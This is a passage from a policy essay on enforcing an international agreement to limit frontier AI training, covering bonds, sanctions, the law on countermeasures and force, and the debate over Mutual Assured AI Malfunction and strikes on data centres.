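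An irreversible violation would almost certainly cause more damage than the developer could pay for, so limits on chips and training would have to prevent it, and liability would deal with smaller failures. A developer whose agents break into another company's servers can usually pay for the damage, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to contain its agents better.

### Sanctions that act early

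A breakout takes several steps, and the parties can penalise each of them. Before it trains anything, a violator may have to take four steps: buy chips through a front company, fit out a building, move staff and falsify a declaration. If each step carries an independent 30% chance of exposure, the other parties will discover the project before training starts about 76% of the time. If they can then stop it, the sanction needed to deter a breakout is about a third of the gain from a successful one, compared with 2.3 times the gain if there were only one 30% chance of exposure.

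The United States has tried to deter nuclear weapons programmes with sanctions that apply long before any test. Laws passed in 1976 and 1977 cut off most American aid to countries that traded in technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium without accepting certain safeguards. Pakistan lost aid in 1979. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help, and in 1981 Congress allowed aid to resume. Pakistan continued its programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

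The parties could apply the leniency suggested earlier to near misses that are reported promptly. Under a similar rule in American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the regulator can still record the violation. An AI agreement could combine such a rule with severe penalties for concealment.

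Personal liability can deter employees when a fine on their company may not. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* gives the usual principle that a company should pay damages equal to the harm it causes, but the paper is about companies that have limited power to punish their own staff. A company can dismiss engineers or withhold their bonuses, but only the state can imprison them.

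The penalty needed to deter an individual can also be much smaller than the penalty needed to deter a state. A government might expect global dominance from a breakout, but an engineer on the project gets a salary and perhaps a promotion, which even a modest risk of prison could outweigh. Scher and colleagues would require each party to punish forbidden research at home, and suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. They also cite a programme that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying AI researchers who lose their work because of the agreement would make a secret project less tempting.

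The threat of prosecution works against rogue companies but not against a state's own project, because no government will prosecute engineers for following its orders. Other countries could freeze the engineers' assets and refuse them visas. The International Criminal Court would help little, since neither the United States nor China is a member.

Bonds posted in advance ensure that penalties can be collected. A developer would deposit money with a neutral institution before receiving permission to run a large cluster, and lose some or all of it after a serious violation. If a company stood to gain $10 billion from a forbidden model and inspectors stopped nine attempts in ten, the bond would have to exceed about $1.1 billion to deter an attempt. If the deposit earned five percentage points less than the company's other investments, it would cost an honest company about $56 million a year.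 A large developer could afford that but a university could not, so the bond should increase with the size of the cluster.

States have occasionally posted something like a bond. Under the 1981 settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, $1 billion of Iran's assets went into an account in the Netherlands to pay American claims. Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account paid many claims, but Iran stopped topping it up in 1992, and a tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had broken its promise. An AI agreement should therefore collect the whole bond at the start. Even then, losing the money would hardly deter a government that expected to dominate the world, so bonds are better suited to companies and smaller states.

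Cutting off a state's chip supply is a heavier penalty, but it acts slowly. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. If they last five years, a state that can no longer buy them loses about a fifth of its stock each year, while a forbidden run on 250,000 chips takes 58 days. The threat may deter a government that plans years ahead, but it won't stop a run that has already started.

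The threat to cut off chips also works only if China is receiving them. An article in Lawfare argues that tighter American export controls strengthen the Chinese system they are meant to weaken, because companies short of resources have more reason to align with the government's priorities. Whether or not that is right, controls that apply regardless of China's behavior cannot deter a violation. To make the threat, the United States would first have to promise China chips in return for compliance, which many in Washington would oppose.

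Automatic triggers make sanctions faster and more credible. If the MIRI draft's Executive Council finds a violation, it may order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but it doesn't have to do any of these. The draft could instead specify a sanction for each type of violation that takes effect unless the Council votes otherwise, much as snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran.

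American law required sanctions after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, and President Clinton imposed them on 13 May, two days after the first test. By July Congress had exempted credit for food exports, partly to protect American wheat farmers. Most of the remaining sanctions ended in September 2001, when the United States wanted support from India and Pakistan after the 9/11 attacks. The law ensured that sanctions began quickly, but it did not keep them in place. If an AI agreement fixes each party's share of the cost of sanctions and compensates for it in advance, exporters will have less reason to lobby for exemptions.

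### How often economic sanctions work, and how fast

The best-known count of how often sanctions work is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and colleagues. The 2007 edition classifies sanctions as at least partly successful in 34% of 204 episodes since the First World War. They succeeded about half the time when they sought a modest policy change, and about 30% of the time when they sought a major one, as sanctions to end a secret ASI project would.

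Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) disputed an earlier version of the count, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the successes. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that the target had not made the concession in eight. Elliott replied that Pape had set the standard too high by giving sanctions no credit when they worked together with force. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but neither count supports relying on sanctions alone to stop a violation.

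These counts may still understate how well sanctions deter, because they leave out cases where the threat alone was enough. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that after American laws of the 1970s made the threat credible, states that depended heavily on the United States no longer started nuclear weapons programmes. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so American sanctions against them usually failed. It is hard to prove that a state would otherwise have started a programme, but the argument fits the formula above, in which S matters most before an attempt.

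The speed of sanctions varies even more than their success rate.

| Target and demand | Pressure began | Target gave way | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: leave the Suez Canal area | November 1956 | December 1956 | Under two months |
| South Korea: cancel a plutonium plant | 1975 | January 1976 | Under a year |
| Libya: hand over two bombing suspects | April 1992 | April 1999 | 7 years |
| Iran: limit its nuclear programme | December 2006 | November 2013 | Almost 7 years |

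These cases are illustrations, and other pressures contributed to each outcome. Britain and South Korea gave way quickly because they depended on the United States, Britain for support in defending the pound and South Korea for troops and loans. Libya and Iran had learned to manage without good relations with the United States. Only Britain clearly gave way within the 145 days that 100,000 H100s would need to reach the assumed danger level.

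A major power would be harder to coerce than any of these countries because it can retaliate. In October 2025, after the United States expanded its export restrictions, China announced strict export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Within three weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. This suggests that economic pressure between them can work quickly when each side can undo what it did, but also that sanctions against either would be expensive for whoever imposed them, and that a government close to a decisive advantage would have much less reason to compromise.

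### What international law allows

Many sanctions need no special legal justification. A state may normally refuse visas, end aid or stop selling chips if it never promised to provide them. It needs a justification when the sanction would break one of its own obligations, for example under a trade agreement. Legally, the sanction is then a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's breach.

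The main rules on countermeasures are in the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Chatham House says the right of injured states to take countermeasures is generally considered part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Countermeasures must aim to make the offender comply with its obligations, and they may not involve the use of force. A state should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

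Sanctions also have to be proportionate. The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* explains that proportionality depends on the importance of the rule and the seriousness of the breach as well as the amount of damage. In one case, France refused to let Pan Am change to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this more severe response because an important principle of air transport policy was at stake.

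The International Court of Justice was stricter in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning its part of the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The court ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

Parties to an AI agreement could use these rulings to argue that a secret training run justifies a strong response even if it has not yet hurt anybody, because the rule it breaks protects an interest of the highest importance. But a sanction designed to make the violator lose several times what it hoped to gain looks like punishment, and according to the commentary, a clearly disproportionate measure may have a punitive aim that the law does not allow. A United Nations record shows that one member of the Commission objected during its debates that countermeasures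 can be punitive in practice.

Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. Another member, in a separate United Nations record, understood the Danube judgment to mean that an irreversible countermeasure is unlawful, though the articles are a little more flexible. Sealing a violator's chips abroad or freezing its money would be easy to defend because the owner can get both back, but destroying the chips would not be easy to defend.

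Timing is a bigger problem for deterrence, because a state can take countermeasures only after a breach. General law therefore gives the parties no right to act against preparations that the agreement allows. If they want to penalise a hidden data centre before it trains anything, the agreement has to forbid hiding one. A state that acts on a false suspicion also risks breaking the law itself, because the target committed no breach.

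It is also unclear whether uninjured states may respond to a violation. The Commission did not recognise a general right for them to take countermeasures, but left the question open. Katselli Proukaki criticises its conclusions and discusses examples of state practice that earlier writers had missed. Parties to an AI agreement would have a fairly good argument that a serious violation injures all of them, as with a disarmament treaty, where one state's breach changes the position of every other party.

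Writing the sanctions into the agreement would be safer. A state that has agreed in advance to lose its bond and chip supply has little ground to object when the others carry out those terms. Similarly, members of the World Trade Organization may retaliate only under its procedures.

### Penalties that keep states out

A state that can refuse to join will consider what might happen if the others wrongly accuse it. Let N be the net benefit of membership to an honest state and e the chance that the others wrongly impose the full sanction on it. The state will join only if N is greater than eS. It will then comply only if complying is better than cheating, which requires (s − e)S to exceed (1 − s)G. The sanction therefore has both a minimum and a maximum:

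(1 − s)G ÷ (s − e) < S < N ÷ e.

The table assumes that success is worth 100 and that membership is worth 5 to an honest state if the agreement covers half of the world's frontier AI capacity, or 10 if it covers all of it. Membership is worth more under full coverage because the agreement restrains more of the state's rivals.

| Capacity covered | Chance of stopping a violation | Chance of a wrongful sanction | Minimum sanction | Maximum sanction |
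|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 5% | 111 | 100 |
| All | 50% | 5% | 111 | 200 |
| Half | 80% | 5% | 27 | 100 |
| Half | 50% | 2% | 104 | 250 |

In the first row no sanction works, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest states out. Wider membership, better detection and fewer mistakes each solve the problem. The problem is serious for a new agreement, which will probably begin with few members and poor detection.

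More careful checking also widens the range of workable sanctions. In the previous section's example, a single test caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites. If the parties imposed the sanction after one flag, it would have to be between about 6 and 100 when the agreement covered half of the capacity. If they waited for a second independent flag, the minimum would rise to about 11 and the maximum to 2,000. But the second check takes time, and if the delay let a fast violator finish, s would fall sharply. To avoid this, the parties could pause the suspect run after one flag and take the bond only after two.

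The model is only an illustration, because it assumes that one state makes one choice with fixed values, while real governments watch each other and change their minds. It also compares average outcomes, but a cautious government might refuse to join because of a small chance of a ruinous mistake, even if membership was worthwhile on average. Compensation for wrongful sanctions would reassure such a government. If the other members repaid half its loss, the maximum sanction would double without reducing the penalty for real violations.

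Penalties for staying out, such as the loss of chip supply, would also make membership more attractive, but mainly to countries that need foreign chips. A major power with its own chip factories could refuse to join, or it could leave and no longer be bound by the sanctions it had agreed to as a member.

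## Stopping a violation by sabotage or force

A state that makes its own chips and has left the agreement has little to fear from sanctions in the short term. The fastest of the sanctions compared in the previous section took one to two months to work, and a cluster of 250,000 H100s can reach the assumed danger level in 58 days. If the state has also expelled the inspectors, the other parties no longer have its consent to cut the cluster's power. They then have to accept the risk, restart their own projects or physically interrupt the training run.

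Several designs therefore allow force as a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in TIME in 2023 that members of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

### Who may act under the MIRI draft, and when

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets any party take Protective Actions, up to military strikes, as a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes cyber operations as the next step after sanctions, followed by seizing or disabling chips.

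The target can be a member, a former member or a state that never joined. Credible evidence that it "imminently intends" to start a forbidden project is enough, even if it hasn't started one. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to seize territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

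Most agreements do not state such threats. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think clear incentives deter violations better, and because written conditions may limit abuse. They hope the draft's short deadlines for handling complaints will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before attacking. But the draft does not require parties to wait, and its exception for "time-sensitive situations" could cover almost any fast training run.

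Because the Executive Council reviews attacks by consensus, the United States could block a finding that an American attack was unjustified. Under the version in *If Anyone Builds It*, a majority of the council could make that finding. Under either version, a small member acting on poor intelligence could start a war between larger ones. It would be safer to let only named parties use force, and to require a technical body to confirm the evidence first unless the training run would finish before it could do so.

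### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not they have an agreement. A government would fear both a rival that controlled a superintelligence and a rival that lost control of one, so it would try to disable a rival's project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would dare to bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

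The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, then attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the target a chance to back down. Under MAIM, states threaten to act first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

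MAIM can work only if states can see a rival's project and know which step would provoke an attack. They must also believe the attack would succeed and the fighting would stay limited. Critics have challenged all these conditions.

**Seeing the project** is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, according to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign governments to spy on them. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that someone who favours MAIM might even advise against the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and, if necessary, interfere. This would do a frontier AI agreement more harm than good, because weak security also makes it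 easier to steal a finished model, which gives the thief the shortest breakout time.

**Knowing the red line** is no easier. Hendrycks and Khoja's example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's essay that this leaves very little time to respond. A company could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can still deter. For instance, no rival has shut down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly what the response would be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a developer can automate its research gradually and in private.

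A frontier AI agreement would help with both conditions. It gives the parties inspections, and a compute threshold is a much clearer line than full automation of research. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of chips. He also finds MAIM's proposed route to transparency circular, because a state is supposed to use threats to gain a view of its rival's project but needs that view before it can make a precise threat. States that negotiate inspections avoid this problem. An agreement does much less to ensure that an attack would work or that the target would not escalate.

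### Would an attack stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger when the United States is the target, because it has many more chips. At 100,000 chips per site, the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China would fill only about eleven sites.

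A partial attack achieves little. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Suppose an attack comes on day 44 of the 58-day run on 250,000 H100s, and the developer has kept a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere. The table shows how long the surviving chips would need to finish training if the developer can still connect them.

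| Share of chips destroyed | Time needed for the last two weeks of training |
|---|---|
| 11% | 16 days |
| 50% | 4 weeks |
| 90% | 20 weeks |
| 99% | 3.8 years |

Even the last figure may be too high. If compute requirements kept falling threefold a year and the developer could use each improvement, it would finish in about 18 months. Once training is complete, destroying the cluster is of little use unless the attacker also finds every copy of the model.

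Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides usually slowed down but carried on, and he has yet to see attacks halt development. He admits the sample is small.

The threat of delay may not deter much either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and the project costs 2. A threat only to wreck the project would then deter the state only if it had more than a 98% chance of stopping the project. To deter at lower odds, the attacker would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

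Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not deter a rival. A determined rival would still have to spend money and time protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But if that protection allowed projects to withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns would be dangerously unstable.

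Another objection is that neither power may ever see enough reason to attack. Wildeford doubts that one state could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney). Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument for the case of an American project and a Chinese attack. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built ASI. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of slowing AI development substantially. These are one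 analyst's guesses, but if the true figure is anywhere near 25%, MAIM is far too unreliable to be the main safeguard against an irreversible violation.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have bombed nuclear facilities to stop other states from building weapons, with mixed results.

| Attack | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Iraq pursued a larger, secret programme until the 1991 Gulf War |
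| Syria, September 2007 | Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States badly damaged enrichment sites | Iran restricted inspections; a second bombing campaign began in February 2026 |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought from France, before it began operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret one. Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Both claims can be true, since the attack removed one route to a weapon but gave Iraq a stronger motive to find another. Inspectors learned the extent of the new programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

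Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor is the best case for force. Israel obtained photographs of the reactor in March and asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the reactor itself in September. It said nothing publicly, which let Syria's president deny the loss and made it easier for him not to retaliate. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had no obvious way to replace the reactor. Israel still took six months from discovery to attack, which would be too slow to stop the 145-day run in the earlier examples.

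**Iran** had more sites, more expertise and a stock of enriched uranium. Shortly before the June 2025 attacks, it held about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the main sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of the uranium.

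Eight months after the strikes, the agency still could not verify how much of the material remained or whether Iran had resumed enriching. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, larger campaign. Bombing has badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but its remaining ability to make a weapon depends largely on what happened to that material, and air strikes cannot determine that.

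A secret AI project would resemble Syria's nuclear program if the state had one large cluster and could not replace the chips. It would resemble Iran's if the state had hidden chips, its own factories or a partly trained model. A model with a trillion weights fits on a disk, so it would be far easier to save from an attack than Iran's uranium. Losing inspections would also be more serious, because if a state expelled inspectors after an attack on one suspicious site, the other parties could no longer monitor any of its declared clusters.

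None of the three targets had nuclear weapons, so their record reveals little about how a nuclear-armed state would respond.

### When international law permits force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

The UN Security Council can act quickly when no permanent member objects. In March 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the bombing began two days later. Force authorised this way could work against a small state or a company operating from one, but not against the United States, China or any other permanent member, which could veto the resolution.

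Self-defence is the more likely justification for an attack on a major power's project, but a training run is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may use force to stop an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from an 1837 British raid on an American steamer, the *Caroline*. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no time for deliberation. Few governments accept a right to use force against a danger that might develop later. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor.

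Some American and British officials prefer a looser test, under which it also matters whether this may be the last chance to act. The final days of a dangerous training run might meet that test. But an attack is more likely to work if it comes early, before the developer has trained a model it can copy. Drawing the red line earlier, at an empty data centre, would therefore make force more effective but weaken its legal basis.

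Scher and colleagues base their Protective Actions on Article 51, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act first. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a bid for dominance through ASI could itself be considered an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Norms may change, and the Security Council did not condemn the strikes on Syria in 2007 or Iran in 2025. But its silence does not make an attack lawful, especially when a permanent member can veto any criticism.

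A threat to use force is also unlawful if using that force would be, according to the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Announcing a plan to bomb data centres could therefore breach the UN Charter even if nobody carried it out. A cyber operation that causes no physical damage is easier to defend legally, because it may not count as a use of force and a state injured by a proven breach could justify it as a countermeasure.

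### Consent written into the agreement

A state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory, for example by inviting in another country's troops. Under the MIRI draft, parties agree in advance not to treat justified Protective Actions as aggression. This would strengthen the attacker's legal position, but lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects at the time of the attack. The UN Charter also takes priority over other treaties, and a treaty that conflicts with the basic prohibition on aggression is void.

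The 1960 treaty that guaranteed the independence of Cyprus shows how such a clause can go wrong. It gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take action if someone violated the settlement, but did not specify whether that included force. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, after a Greek-backed coup. Cyprus rejected this reading, and Turkish troops are still on the island. The African Union's founding treaty is clearer. It lets the organisation intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but only if the assembly of its members decides to. The Union has never used this power to send troops against a government's will.

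Drafters could follow the African example by having a collective body decide and listing what it may authorise. It would be fairly safe legally for a state to consent to foreign staff disconnecting a named data centre, but consent to "necessary" military action anywhere in the country would risk the kind of dispute that followed in Cyprus.

Members' consent to enforcement does not bind states that never joined. A state that has withdrawn could argue that its consent ended with its membership, even though the MIRI draft says that such a state remains subject to Protective Actions. For both groups, the Security Council could authorise limited measures in advance, to take effect if a technical body confirmed a dangerous project. The five permanent members might accept this for other countries, but probably not for themselves.

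### When the violator has nuclear weapons

Governments have considered attacking the nuclear programmes of states that had the bomb or were about to get it. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked them. In 1994 the United States planned an attack on North Korea's reactor. None of these attacks took place, and North Korea's facilities have been even harder to attack since it tested a weapon.

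Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In May 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. A few weeks later Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers designed to carry nuclear weapons. Neither case led to nuclear use. But India was not trying to destroy something Pakistan thought it needed to survive, and Ukraine damaged only part of a very large arsenal. A government that thought it was close to decisive power, or that saw an attack on its data centres as the start of a wider war, might respond very differently.

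If nuclear war and the harm from a violation would be equally bad, an attack makes sense only if

chance the project would do irreversible harm × chance the attack prevents it > chance the attack causes nuclear war.

In an earlier example, a site flagged by two independent checks had a 78% chance of being a real violation. If one real violation in ten would do irreversible harm, the site has about an 8% chance of doing such harm. An attack with an even chance of preventing the harm would reduce that risk by about 4 percentage points. The attack would be a mistake if it carried a 5% risk of nuclear war.

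People who fear ASI most would reject the assumption that the harms are equal. If they think an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad as nuclear war, because nobody would survive it, the acceptable risk of war rises to 39%. So Scher and colleagues can agree with their critics about how dangerous an attack is and still disagree about whether to allow one. The risk of war also grows with each attack. Five attacks in fifty years, each with a 5% chance of causing nuclear war, would give a 23% chance of at least one.

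Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both countries would build up their resilience, including by hiding, dispersing and defending their data centres. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a preventive war. His plan is much safer than MAIM if he is right, but it would leave nobody able to stop a sudden breakout if one did occur. The plan also fits poorly with a frontier AI agreement, because inspectors can't monitor data centres that a state has dispersed and is trying to hide.

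Under an agreement, the two powers could promise not to strike each other's declared data centres as long as inspectors had full access to them. This would give each power a reason to keep its chips under inspection, and would answer the fear that a registry is a list of targets. A state that expelled the inspectors would lose this protection, although the UN Charter's ban on force would still apply.

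The parties could also make any attack less dangerous. Delaney mentions building data centres far from military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. The data centres should be especially far from nuclear forces and command centres. Advance warning can also help. On 23 June 2025, Iran gave notice before it responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. Nobody died, and a ceasefire began the next day.

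Force is still not a dependable way to stop the United States or China. The other parties would do better to rely on measures that work before a crisis, such as chip licences that both countries must sign, and to keep the two countries' clusters too small for a rapid breakout. If those measures fail, the remaining governments will have to choose between accepting a violation they believe could be irreversible and going to war, which could also do irreversible damage.
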